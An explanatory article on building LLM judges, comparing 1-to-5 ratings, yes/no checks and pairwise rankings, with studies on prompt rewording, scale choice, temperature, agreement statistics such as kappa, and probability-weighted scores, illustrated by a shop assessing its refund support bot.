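# Designing an LLM judge: rating scales, yes/no questions, forced rankings and baselines

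## What an LLM judge does and how its answers are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) prompted to assess a piece of text, usually another language model's output, such as a reply to a customer, a summary or an exam answer. Older automatic measures count how many words an output shares with a reference answer, which works badly when a question has many good answers. People can do better, but they are slow and expensive when there are thousands of outputs to read, so developers turn to LLM judges. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of official AI evaluators, calls automated evaluations, often graded by an LLM, "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI.

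The name "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and had GPT-4 judge chatbots' answers to them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

There is still no standard way to build an LLM judge. Researchers typically choose the prompt, rating scale and model by intuition, so two studies could reach different conclusions about the same facts (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*).

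### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose an online shop gives a full refund within 30 days of purchase and no refund after that. It has just built a new version of its support bot. The old and new versions have each answered the same 200 customer questions, so there are 400 replies to assess. The shop wants to know whether the new version is better and how often each version gets the refund policy wrong.

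The judge's prompt has to contain the task (here the customer's question), the output (the bot's reply), the criteria, and the form the answer should take. The shop could ask for a rating, meaning a grade for one reply seen alone:

> A shop gives full refunds within 30 days of purchase and none after that. A customer asked: {question}. The shop's bot replied: {reply}. Rate the reply for accuracy and helpfulness from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Return only the number.

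Or it could use a yes/no check, which is one question about one reply with two allowed answers:

> A shop gives full refunds within 30 days of purchase and none after that. A customer asked: {question}. The shop's bot replied: {reply}. Is everything in the reply about refunds true under this policy? Return only YES or NO.

Or it could show the judge both replies and ask for a pairwise comparison:

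> A shop gives full refunds within 30 days of purchase and none after that. A customer asked: {question}. Reply A is: {old reply}. Reply B is: {new reply}. Which reply serves the customer better? Return only A, B or TIE.

If the judge can't answer TIE, the comparison becomes a forced ranking. The rating and the yes/no check each take 400 calls to the judge, one per reply. The comparison takes 200 calls, or 400 if the shop shows the judge every pair in both orders to guard against position bias. Position bias is a preference for an output because of its position in the prompt.

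These formats aren't interchangeable. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a survey of the research, Eugene Yan points out that comparison doesn't suit some properties, such as faithfulness, because a response is either faithful to its source or it isn't. If both versions of the bot promise a refund on day 34, an answer of A, B or TIE won't show that they did. Yan finds comparison more reliable for matters of taste such as tone and persuasiveness.

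Designers often add a reference answer to the prompt. The blog post *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) quotes an example from Meta's recipes for its Llama 3 models. The judge receives a question, a "teacher's answer" and a "student's answer", and must return YES if the student's answer is correct according to the teacher's and NO otherwise. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the same approach with 600 very hard exam questions, giving their judges the question, a model's answer and the verified answer. The judges returned "correct" or "incorrect" in structured text that a program could read.

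A formatting problem in a judge's output can remove one kind of question from an evaluation without anyone noticing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists, with a YES or NO for each item. For 30 answers, the program that reads the judge's output could not extract ten clean verdicts. All 30 belonged to three questions, two of which dropped out of the results entirely.

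### What kind of number a rating is

The grades a judge gives, such as a 4, may only put answers in order. Such a scale is ordinal, and the spacing between its grades is unknown. Averaging makes sense on an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius.

The difference can decide which bot wins. Suppose the old bot's replies to two questions earn a 2 and a 5, and the new bot's replies earn a 3 and a 3. The old bot averages 3.5 and the new one 3.0, so the old bot wins. But perhaps a 2 means that the reply gives the wrong refund period, and a 3 means that it is right but curt. Then the step from 2 to 3 is much bigger than the steps above it. If the grades 1 to 5 are given values that reflect this, say 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5, the old bot averages 3.0 and the new one 4.0. The new bot now wins, even though the order of the grades is the same.

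A yes/no check avoids this, because the share of replies that pass is a plain count. But it doesn't record how serious a failure is, so a reply that invents a 90-day refund period counts the same as one that is off by one day.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when the shop runs the same reply through it twice or changes only the reply's layout. Validity is how closely the judge's answers match the quality they are meant to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid. If it returned YES for all 400 replies every time, it would be perfectly reliable but of no use to the shop.

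Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured separately how often judges keep their verdict after a harmless edit and how often they change it after a meaningful one. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The harmless edits changed only the claim's formatting, register or word order. The meaningful edits made the claim broader or more certain, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or deleting "may". Three human annotators labelled every edit, and the test included only those that a majority read as intended. Across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, as it should. It changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, and after 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

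The 31.9% does not measure how often judges miss errors in general. The researchers converted the judges' graded answers into verdicts using cut-offs that kept the stability figure at 90% or more, and cut-offs chosen for stability make verdicts harder to shift. The edits were also deliberately tiny, such as a missing "may", which is a subtler error than a wrong refund period. The experiment does show that the stability figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

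Validity can also fail because the designer asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study that was meant to count false assertions by LLM agents working together. The judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when scored the same way, so a better model would not have helped. The shop could make the same mistake by failing every reply that mentions a 60-day refund, since some of those replies will be correcting a customer who thought the shop offered one.

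*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks reliability first and compares the judge with people second, which is a sensible order for the shop. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between outputs, and treats anything above 0.7 as acceptable. Zhu objects to this threshold because the share depends on the outputs as well as on the judge. If a judge scores 200 replies that are all about equally good, there is little real difference to find, so the figure drops even though the judge is no worse than before.

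Zhu computed a related figure for a set of science answers, a standard coefficient for how consistent a test's items are with one another. He got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the error-free answer key. In simulation, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, he could move the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing the set of answers. He concludes that a statement about the judge itself needs either correct labels to compare with or a test that varies the wording of the judge's instructions. Comparison with correct labels showed that the judge was lenient, meaning that it tended to err by passing what should fail. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there.

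### Measuring agreement

In practice the "correct labels" are usually human labels, people's judgments on a sample of the outputs. Many researchers skip them: Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against people. Those who do compare the two generally report one of these figures:

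- Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same answer.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, given how often each of them uses each answer.
- Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but takes any number of raters, tolerates gaps in the data, and can treat a near miss on a scale as milder than a wide one.
- The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings, and gives the share of their total variation that comes from differences between the outputs and not from the raters or from noise.

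People don't agree perfectly with each other either. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences from 1 to 7, agreement among the raters (alpha) was 0.86 for how positive or negative a sentence was and 0.68 for how toxic it was. We shouldn't expect a judge to match human toxicity ratings very closely when the raters themselves disagree this much.

Kappa is worth working through once. Suppose the shop's judge and a member of staff each pass or fail the same 100 replies:

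| | Staff member passes | Staff member fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 replies, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each of them passes 90 replies and fails 10. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would both have passed a given reply with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both have failed it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that was achievable above chance:

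kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

Yan says a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is usually read as "moderate" agreement, which is weaker than the 90% raw agreement suggests. The table shows that the judge caught only five of the ten replies the staff member failed. A judge that passed every reply would also have 90% raw agreement here, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa, however, depends on the share of replies that are bad. If half were bad, with 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails and the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. So you can't directly compare kappas from sets of outputs with different shares of failures.

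### The usual advice, and who gives it

People who build LLM judges for a living tend to give the same advice. They recommend avoiding rating scales and asking yes/no questions instead. Where no yes/no question captures the quality being judged, they recommend making the judge choose between outputs. They also recommend comparing outputs against a fixed baseline, writing the criteria down, and having the judge explain its answers.

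The best-known case for yes/no judgments comes from Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up their evaluations. In his guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, he complains about dashboards full of scores from 1 to 5: "What makes something a 3 versus a 4? Nobody knows". He wants one person who knows the subject to decide whether each output passes or fails and to write a critique explaining why, which then goes into the judge's prompt as an example. He describes doing this at Honeycomb, a company whose assistant turns plain-English requests into data queries. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with the company's expert more than 90% of the time. About half of those queries were failures, so 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of around 0.8. Husain warns against relying on raw agreement when failures are rare.

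He gives his reasons most compactly in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). He argues that the difference between adjacent grades is subjective and annotators draw it in different places, that annotators choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision, and that scales need larger samples to show a statistically significant difference between two systems. For critics who want to see gradual progress, he suggests splitting the quality into several yes/no checks and reporting, for example, that an answer contained four of five expected facts.

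Others give similar advice. The programmer Simon Willison recommended Husain's method in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (2024). Yan has his own judges return binary answers where possible so that he can calculate what share of the bad outputs they catch. Evidently AI and Arize, two companies that sell evaluation tools, advise using named categories instead of open-ended numbers. Arize's reason is that a judge has no memory of the score it gave the previous output. These sources are less independent than they look, because Husain and Yan recommend each other's work and Willison was summarising Husain.

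Husain's reasons also come from experience rather than experiments, and the first two are about people. A language model may or may not favor the middle of a scale as a tired annotator does. The point about sample size is the weakest. If grades are informative, reducing them to pass or fail loses some of that information. For a quality that follows a bell curve and is split at its midpoint, the pass/fail version needs about 57% more outputs to detect the same small shift. Husain can still be right if the grades are noisy enough to cancel their advantage, which depends on the judge and the scale.

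## Why scores on a rating scale are unstable

A reply's grade can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the reply. Suppose the shop's judge gives one of the bot's replies a 3 out of 5. It might have given a 4 with a slightly different prompt, or the equivalent of a 4 if the shop had asked for a grade out of 10. It might also give a 4 tomorrow even if the shop changes nothing. Another problem is that grades can barely differ even when the replies differ in quality. If almost every reply gets a 4, the shop can't tell its two bots apart.

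A language model picks its answer by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable option. At higher temperatures, it draws one at random, favoring the more probable ones.

Suppose the judge gives "3" a probability of 0.48 and "4" a probability of 0.46. At temperature 0 it prints 3 every time, so the score looks certain. At temperature 1 it prints 4 nearly half the time. If a small change of wording moves 0.02 of probability from "3" to "4", the judge at temperature 0 prints 4 every time. Scores from judges that reason before answering can also vary because the reasoning can differ from run to run.

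### Rewording the prompt

The most careful test of rewording is *JudgeSense* (2026), by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang. They tested 25 judges on 880 items across four tasks. In the first task, the judge rated how coherent a summary was, from 1 to 5. In the second, it answered YES or NO when asked whether a statement was true. In the third, it chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and in the fourth, which of two chatbot responses was better.

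A judge's answers can differ even when the prompt stays the same, so counting the answers that differ between two wordings doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The researchers therefore gave each item to each judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The repeats show how often the answers differ with the same wording, and subtracting that leaves the disagreement due to the new wording. The wordings were very similar. One coherence prompt began "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)" and another began "How coherent is the following text?"

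| Task | Allowed answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Truth of a statement | YES or NO | 0.057 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 0.034 |

In the first row, rewording changed the grades of about 18 more summaries in every 100 than repetition did. For one of the shop's bots, with 200 replies, the same difference would be about 36 replies.

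Repeating the same prompt does not show whether a judge's scores depend on the prompt's wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence grade on 99.8% of exact repeats, but on only 79.2% of summaries when the wording changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement fell from 100% to 66.8%.

A judge can also look insensitive to wording because it is so noisy. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 63.0% of the repeats and 62.8% of the rewordings. It changed so many grades on repeats that rewording made little further difference. The researchers therefore set aside any result where a judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats, which left 19 of the 25 judges on the coherence task.

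Part of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the number of allowed answers. A grade can cross four boundaries on a five-point scale but only one on a yes/no question. To see how much this mattered, the researchers regrouped the existing coherence grades, counting 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low". The loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, only about a third more than for the yes/no question. Most of the changes had been by a single grade, and a change from 2 to 3, for example, no longer counted. A different cut-off would have removed a different share of the loss.

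This favors yes/no checks, but less strongly than it seems to. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a two-valued answer can hide drift. If a judge's confidence in YES falls from near certainty to a slight leaning, it still outputs YES and appears perfectly consistent. On a five-point scale, the same shift might turn a 5 into a 4 and count as a change. The experiment also didn't use the same question in both formats. The yes/no task was about truth, while the rating task was about coherence, which is vaguer. Even the best judge matched the human coherence grade on only 45% of the summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched 35%.

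The study has other limits. All five coherence prompts described only the ends of the scale, so the judges had to decide what a 2, a 3 and a 4 meant. A scale that describes every grade might give better results. The study included no OpenAI models. Models from the same developer also tend to behave alike, so the 25 judges don't provide 25 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, the researchers could show only for coherence and truth that the loss exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss they considered meaningful.

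Rewording the prompt may change a ranking less than it changes the grades. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10 under three different prompts. The general level of the scores moved, but the rankings of the solutions correlated above 0.9 across prompts. Each score was an average of 64 calls, which removes most of the random variation, so rankings from single calls would probably correlate less. If the shop grades both bots with the same prompt, a shift that raises all the grades together won't affect the comparison. But if the shop edits the prompt in March, such a shift will distort a comparison of March's average with February's.

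### Changing the scale

If the choice of scale didn't affect a judge's scoring, an item that got 4 out of 5 would get 8 out of 10 or 80 out of 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six judges score items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study converted the scores to a common range and calculated the intraclass correlation between each judge's scores on the three scales. A value of 1 would mean that the scale made no difference.

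The average correlation across judges was 0.96 for moral dilemmas and 0.95 for statements that might be toxic, but only 0.74 for chatbots' answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. On those answers, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.87 and the much smaller Mistral 7B only 0.48. All the judges ran at temperature 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even if they had used the same scale twice.

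In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same outputs on 13 scales and changed nothing else. They converted every score to a 0–100 range and used the 0–5 scale as the reference. Across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of the scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points.

Nobody would choose some of these scales, such as 0.74 to 1.48, on which 24% of the scores moved that far. Fewer scores did on ordinary scales. When the judge graded from 0 to 100, fewer than 10% of the scores moved by more than 10 points on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions, 24% did. These percentages are rough, since on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the 0.74–1.48 scale moved 28.8% of the scores in one experiment and 13.8% in another.

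Average scores also changed with the scale. The same Arena-Hard responses averaged 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. A team that switched scales between two evaluations could easily take a drop like that as evidence of a worse model.

Using a scale of 6 to 7 moved 16% of the scores by more than 10 points, while using a scale of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5% of them by that much, probably because the judge tends to use round numbers. If it gives a perfect answer a 7 on the second scale, that score converts to only 80 out of 100.

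#### Which scale agrees best with people

Li and colleagues also had twelve graduate students rate 150 of the items on all three scales, to find out which scale brings the judges' scores closest to people's. The intraclass correlation between the students' average scores and the judges' was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale on this basis.

The evidence for that choice is weak. The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is tiny for a sample of 150 items, and the best scale changes with the task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 0–100 did best on a sentence-similarity test. The human raters may also partly explain the poor results for 0–10. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed.

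The result doesn't mean that fewer grades are better, because the experiment varied the range of the numbers and not how many grades a rater could choose from. Everyone could give fractional scores on every scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* did vary the number of grades. Going from three to five modestly raised the judges' reliability, and going to seven brought no consistent further gain.

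The strongest evidence against a blanket ban on rating scales comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff. They had ten models rate about 500 short sentences for sentiment, from negative to positive, and about 500 others for toxicity. For each task, they tested all 120 combinations of model, three levels of prompt detail, and four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100. They then converted all the scores to the 1–7 range and compared them with each sentence's average human rating, from 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

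On average, a design's mean score was 0.11 points away from the human mean. This slightly understates the error, because sentences rated too high cancel out sentences rated too low. The average error per sentence was 0.49 points (0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity), which is still small on a seven-point scale.

Finer scales gave slightly smaller errors, averaging 0.44 points on the 0–1 scale and 0.43 on the 0–100 scale, against 0.51 on the 1–7 scale. Rounding may explain the difference. The average of 15 people's ratings can be 4.6, but a judge that can only give whole grades has to answer 4 or 5, so even a perfect judge would miss by about a quarter of a point on average.

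Changing only the rating scale shifted a judge's mean toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points, mostly because of the −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average was 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think judges read 0 as "neutral" when it was the middle of the toxicity scale. A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 has given it the equivalent of a 4 out of 7, which the human raters' instructions defined as moderately toxic.

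The choice of scale also changed which judge ranked best. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point scales and between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. The ten models had similar results, so small changes reordered them. Judging the tone of one sentence is probably easier than judging whether a support reply is helpful, so the shop's judge may make larger errors than these.

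#### When the labels carry a meaning of their own

The problem with the −3 to 3 scale suggests that a judge's prior associations with a scale's labels affect its scores. James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, found a larger effect in a small test, reported in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*. The same item got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale of A to E, where A meant highly sexist.

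Padolsey suggests that models learn from things like star ratings that higher is better, and so avoid giving a high number to something bad. That is plausible, but this comparison can't settle it, because it covers one item, the models date from 2025, and the switch to letters also put the worst grade first. The toxicity ratings are some evidence against a strong effect. A high number meant something bad there too, yet no design's mean on the 1–7 scale was more than 0.27 points from the human mean.

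#### Why the averages look better than the grades

The small errors in the averages are compatible with the large effects of rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues count every grade that changes, even by one point, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff mostly look at averages, where changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose a new wording changes 36 of the bot's 200 grades by one point each. If 20 go up and 16 go down, the bot's average rises by 4/200, or 0.02 points. If all 36 go up, it rises by 0.18. In both cases 36 replies have a different grade, which matters a lot if the shop uses individual grades, for instance to send every reply below 3 to a member of staff.

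### Running the same prompt again

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) measured how much a judge's grades vary when it grades the same response repeatedly. Twelve judges graded pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, grading each response ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave a response their most common grade for it 70–80% of the time, while the least consistent, such as Llama 8B, did so 40–50% of the time.

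Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's scores more repeatable, but how much more depends on the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for 11 judges that marked essays. The higher temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, and one judge became completely consistent at 0. The judges' harshness shifted by no more than 9 points in 1,000, so lowering the temperature did not correct judges that were too harsh or too lenient.

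Designers can't always control the temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time through software that runs a model as an agent. The software sent the items in batches of fifty and had no temperature setting. On exact repeats, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4% for coherence grades, but only from 100% to 91.0% for yes/no answers about truth. So the shop should test its judge in the software it will use.

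Yes/no answers can also be unstable. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three LLM judges three times on identical prompts and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, a question with two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.79. When they had to choose the better of two conversations or call a tie, the same judges scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.

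When three judges repeatedly rated summaries from 1 to 5, two of them agreed well with their own earlier ratings of coherence and factual consistency, but agreement was low for all three on fluency. This low agreement may just mean that almost all the summaries were fluent, since alpha, like kappa, can be low when the outputs barely differ. Either way, stability depends on the quality being judged as well as the answer format.

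Switching to a different judge can change verdicts more often than rerunning the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its earlier verdict about 86% of the time at temperature 1, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

Random variation in grades shrinks when you average over many replies. If a reply's grade varies between runs of the judge with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and this variation is independent across replies, the average over 200 replies has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √200, or about 0.035 points. Averaging doesn't remove bias from the wording or the scale, because that bias can push every grade in the same direction.

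Even small variation in a judge's scores can matter when systems are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, repeated its judge's assessments ten times on 200 outputs per task. The uncertainty in the averages was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

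### Bunching and ties

A judge can give the same grade every time and still fail to tell outputs apart. Girrbach and colleagues took pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other and had judges score each response alone. The judges usually gave the preferred response more than 8 out of 10, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 still gave the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute this to most responses looking good when there is nothing to compare them with.

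They report how often each judge gave the preferred response a higher grade, and how often it gave it a grade at least as high. The difference between these is the share of ties. For three of the 12 judges, the results work out as follows:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
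| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Adding grades to a scale breaks ties, but this only helps if the judge can distinguish the finer differences. With ten grades, Llama put 11.1 percentage points more of the pairs in the same order as GPT-4 and 4.3 points more in the opposite order, so it gained overall. InternLM broke about half its ties, but the new orderings were split almost evenly between matching GPT-4's order and reversing it. Among all the pairs it separated on the 1–10 scale, it agreed with GPT-4 only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

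GPT-4's preferences aren't always right either, and some tied pairs may have been equally good. But ties in half the cases are a serious problem for anyone who needs to pick the best of several drafts. To address this, Girrbach and colleagues use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible grade, which can separate two responses that both get an 8.

Judges differ in how much of the scale they use. On the mathematics problems in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen3 models scored most solutions close to 10, while two of OpenAI's open models used a broad part of the 1–10 range on the same task.

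Other judges rarely give high scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), people gave a 4 or a 5 in about 25% of their ratings across six writing traits. In one group of five judges, none gave those grades more than 9.3% of the time on any trait. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines judges that push clinical scores towards the middle of the scale. The danger is that screening misses a patient who should have an extreme score but gets an ordinary one.

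So the shop can't assume that its judge is too generous. It can easily check for bunching by counting how often the judge uses each grade and comparing the counts with a sample of human grades, since many 5s might just mean that the bot is good.

### Averaging the grades

An average can mislead even when the grades are perfectly repeatable, because changing the spacing between the grades can change which bot has the higher average, as in the earlier example.

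A bot's average score equals the value of the lowest grade plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step multiplied by the share of replies that reach the higher grade. If one bot has at least as large a share of replies as the other at or above every grade, its average can't be lower, however the grades are spaced. If each bot has the larger share at or above some grades, the spacing determines which has the higher average.

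Suppose the shop's results look like this:

| Share of replies graded | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 96% | 99% |
| 3 or higher | 90% | 97% |
| 4 or higher | 70% | 68% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% |

With equal steps of one point, the old bot averages 1 + 0.96 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 3.96 and the new bot averages 1 + 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.68 + 0.30 = 3.94, so the old bot is slightly ahead. But suppose the step from 2 to 3 separates a wrong refund period from a right one, and the shop thinks that step should count double. Then the old bot averages 4.86 and the new bot averages 4.91, so the new bot is ahead.

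The old bot gives more excellent replies, and the new bot gives fewer bad ones. The shop has to decide which matters more, and for that it needs the shares of excellent and bad replies as well as the average score.

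## When to keep a rating scale and how to steady it

A rating scale still makes sense when quality comes in degrees, because a pass/fail verdict can't separate a reply that barely answers the question from an excellent one. A scale also takes fewer calls to the judge than pairwise comparison. Rating 1,000 replies takes 1,000 calls, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. Sorting algorithms need far fewer comparisons than that, but the judge still has to read each reply several times.

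Ratings are also useful for tracking results over time when there is no fixed system to compare against. The shop can rate each new version of its bot, as long as the judge, prompt and scale stay the same.

### Ratings against rankings in search

Researchers who use LLMs to rank search results tend to believe the models compare documents better than they grade them one by one. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies did not test grading fairly, because they mostly compared rankings with yes/no judgments of relevance.

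For each search query, they took the top 100 documents from a standard keyword search. The judge either graded each document alone or put lists of documents in order of relevance. A sorting algorithm combined the shorter lists into a full ranking. The researchers measured the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. Averaging GPT-4o's results over the ten public datasets gives:

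| Method | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2 grades | 0.527 |
| 3 grades | 0.558 |
| 5 grades | 0.568 |
| 7 grades | 0.574 |
| 11 grades | 0.571 |
| Ranking a list | 0.585 |

Ranking's lead shrank from 0.058 with two grades to 0.014 with eleven, and five grades closed about 70% of the gap. The score fell on one dataset, Touché, where the task is to find arguments. It dropped from 0.427 with two grades to 0.359 with eleven, possibly because the general-purpose relevance prompt didn't suit the task.

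The full experiment tested four models on ten datasets, giving 40 combinations. Ranking was significantly better than 11-grade ratings in only nine of them, all on the same three datasets. That doesn't prove the methods are equally good. With GPT-4o, ranking scored higher on nine of the ten datasets, though often by a tiny margin.

The models may also have seen the public datasets in training, which could hide a difference between the methods. So the researchers built a new test from 334 queries about US tax law, with relevance labels that experts produced after the models' training data ended. On this test, ranking was significantly better in almost every comparison, although its lead was small for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ranking also used about 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

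Sometimes the grade itself matters more than the order, so Godfrey and colleagues had the judge rank a list and grade every document in it at the same time. Seeing the alternatives didn't reliably improve the grades. Compared with grading each document alone, the combined task made the grades significantly better at separating relevant from irrelevant documents in 10 of the 40 combinations and significantly worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure.

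These findings carry over only partly to open-ended text. Relevance is a fairly narrow property, and NDCG depends only on the order of documents within each query, so it isn't affected if a judge is harsher on some queries than on others. The same inconsistency could distort the average score of the shop's bot. Judges also agree less with people on open-ended text. On the 0–5 scale, Li and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation between judges and people was 0.905 for the similarity of two sentences, but only 0.517 for answers to MT-Bench questions.

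*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides some direct evidence on open-ended text. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o picked the answer that people preferred about 83% of the time when it rated each answer on its own, and about 86% of the time when it ranked all six answers to a question together. So the gap is modest there too, at least for a strong judge and with the scoring method described next.

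### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

The printed grade hides how close the judge came to choosing another one, but the probabilities behind it don't. If the API (the interface through which a program calls the model) returns them, the shop can compute a finer score:

1. Ask the judge to return only the grade, so that the next token is the grade.
2. Request the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. APIs usually give them as logarithms, which have to be converted back.
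3. Keep the probabilities of the valid grades and divide each by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each grade by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose that, for one reply, the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.57 and "5" a probability of 0.38, with the remaining 0.05 on tokens that aren't grades. Dividing both probabilities by their sum, 0.95, gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. For a second reply, the probabilities are 0.9 on "4" and 0.1 on "5", so the score is 4.1. The judge prints 4 both times, but the first reply has the higher score.

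This also makes scores steadier. In the earlier example, where a small rewording changes the printed grade from 3 to 4, the averaged score rises by only about 0.02.

Some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" mixes the lowest grade with the highest. A scale that stops at 9 or below avoids this.

#### Does the average beat the most likely grade?

Wang and colleagues compared the two on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They used four judges, with and without written reasoning, on two benchmarks. The average (or mean) was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. Only a third of the cases involved single ratings, since the rest showed the judge two responses at once, but the single ratings gained a lot. These are the results on RewardBench, the larger benchmark, for judges that rated responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning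 first:

| Judge | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

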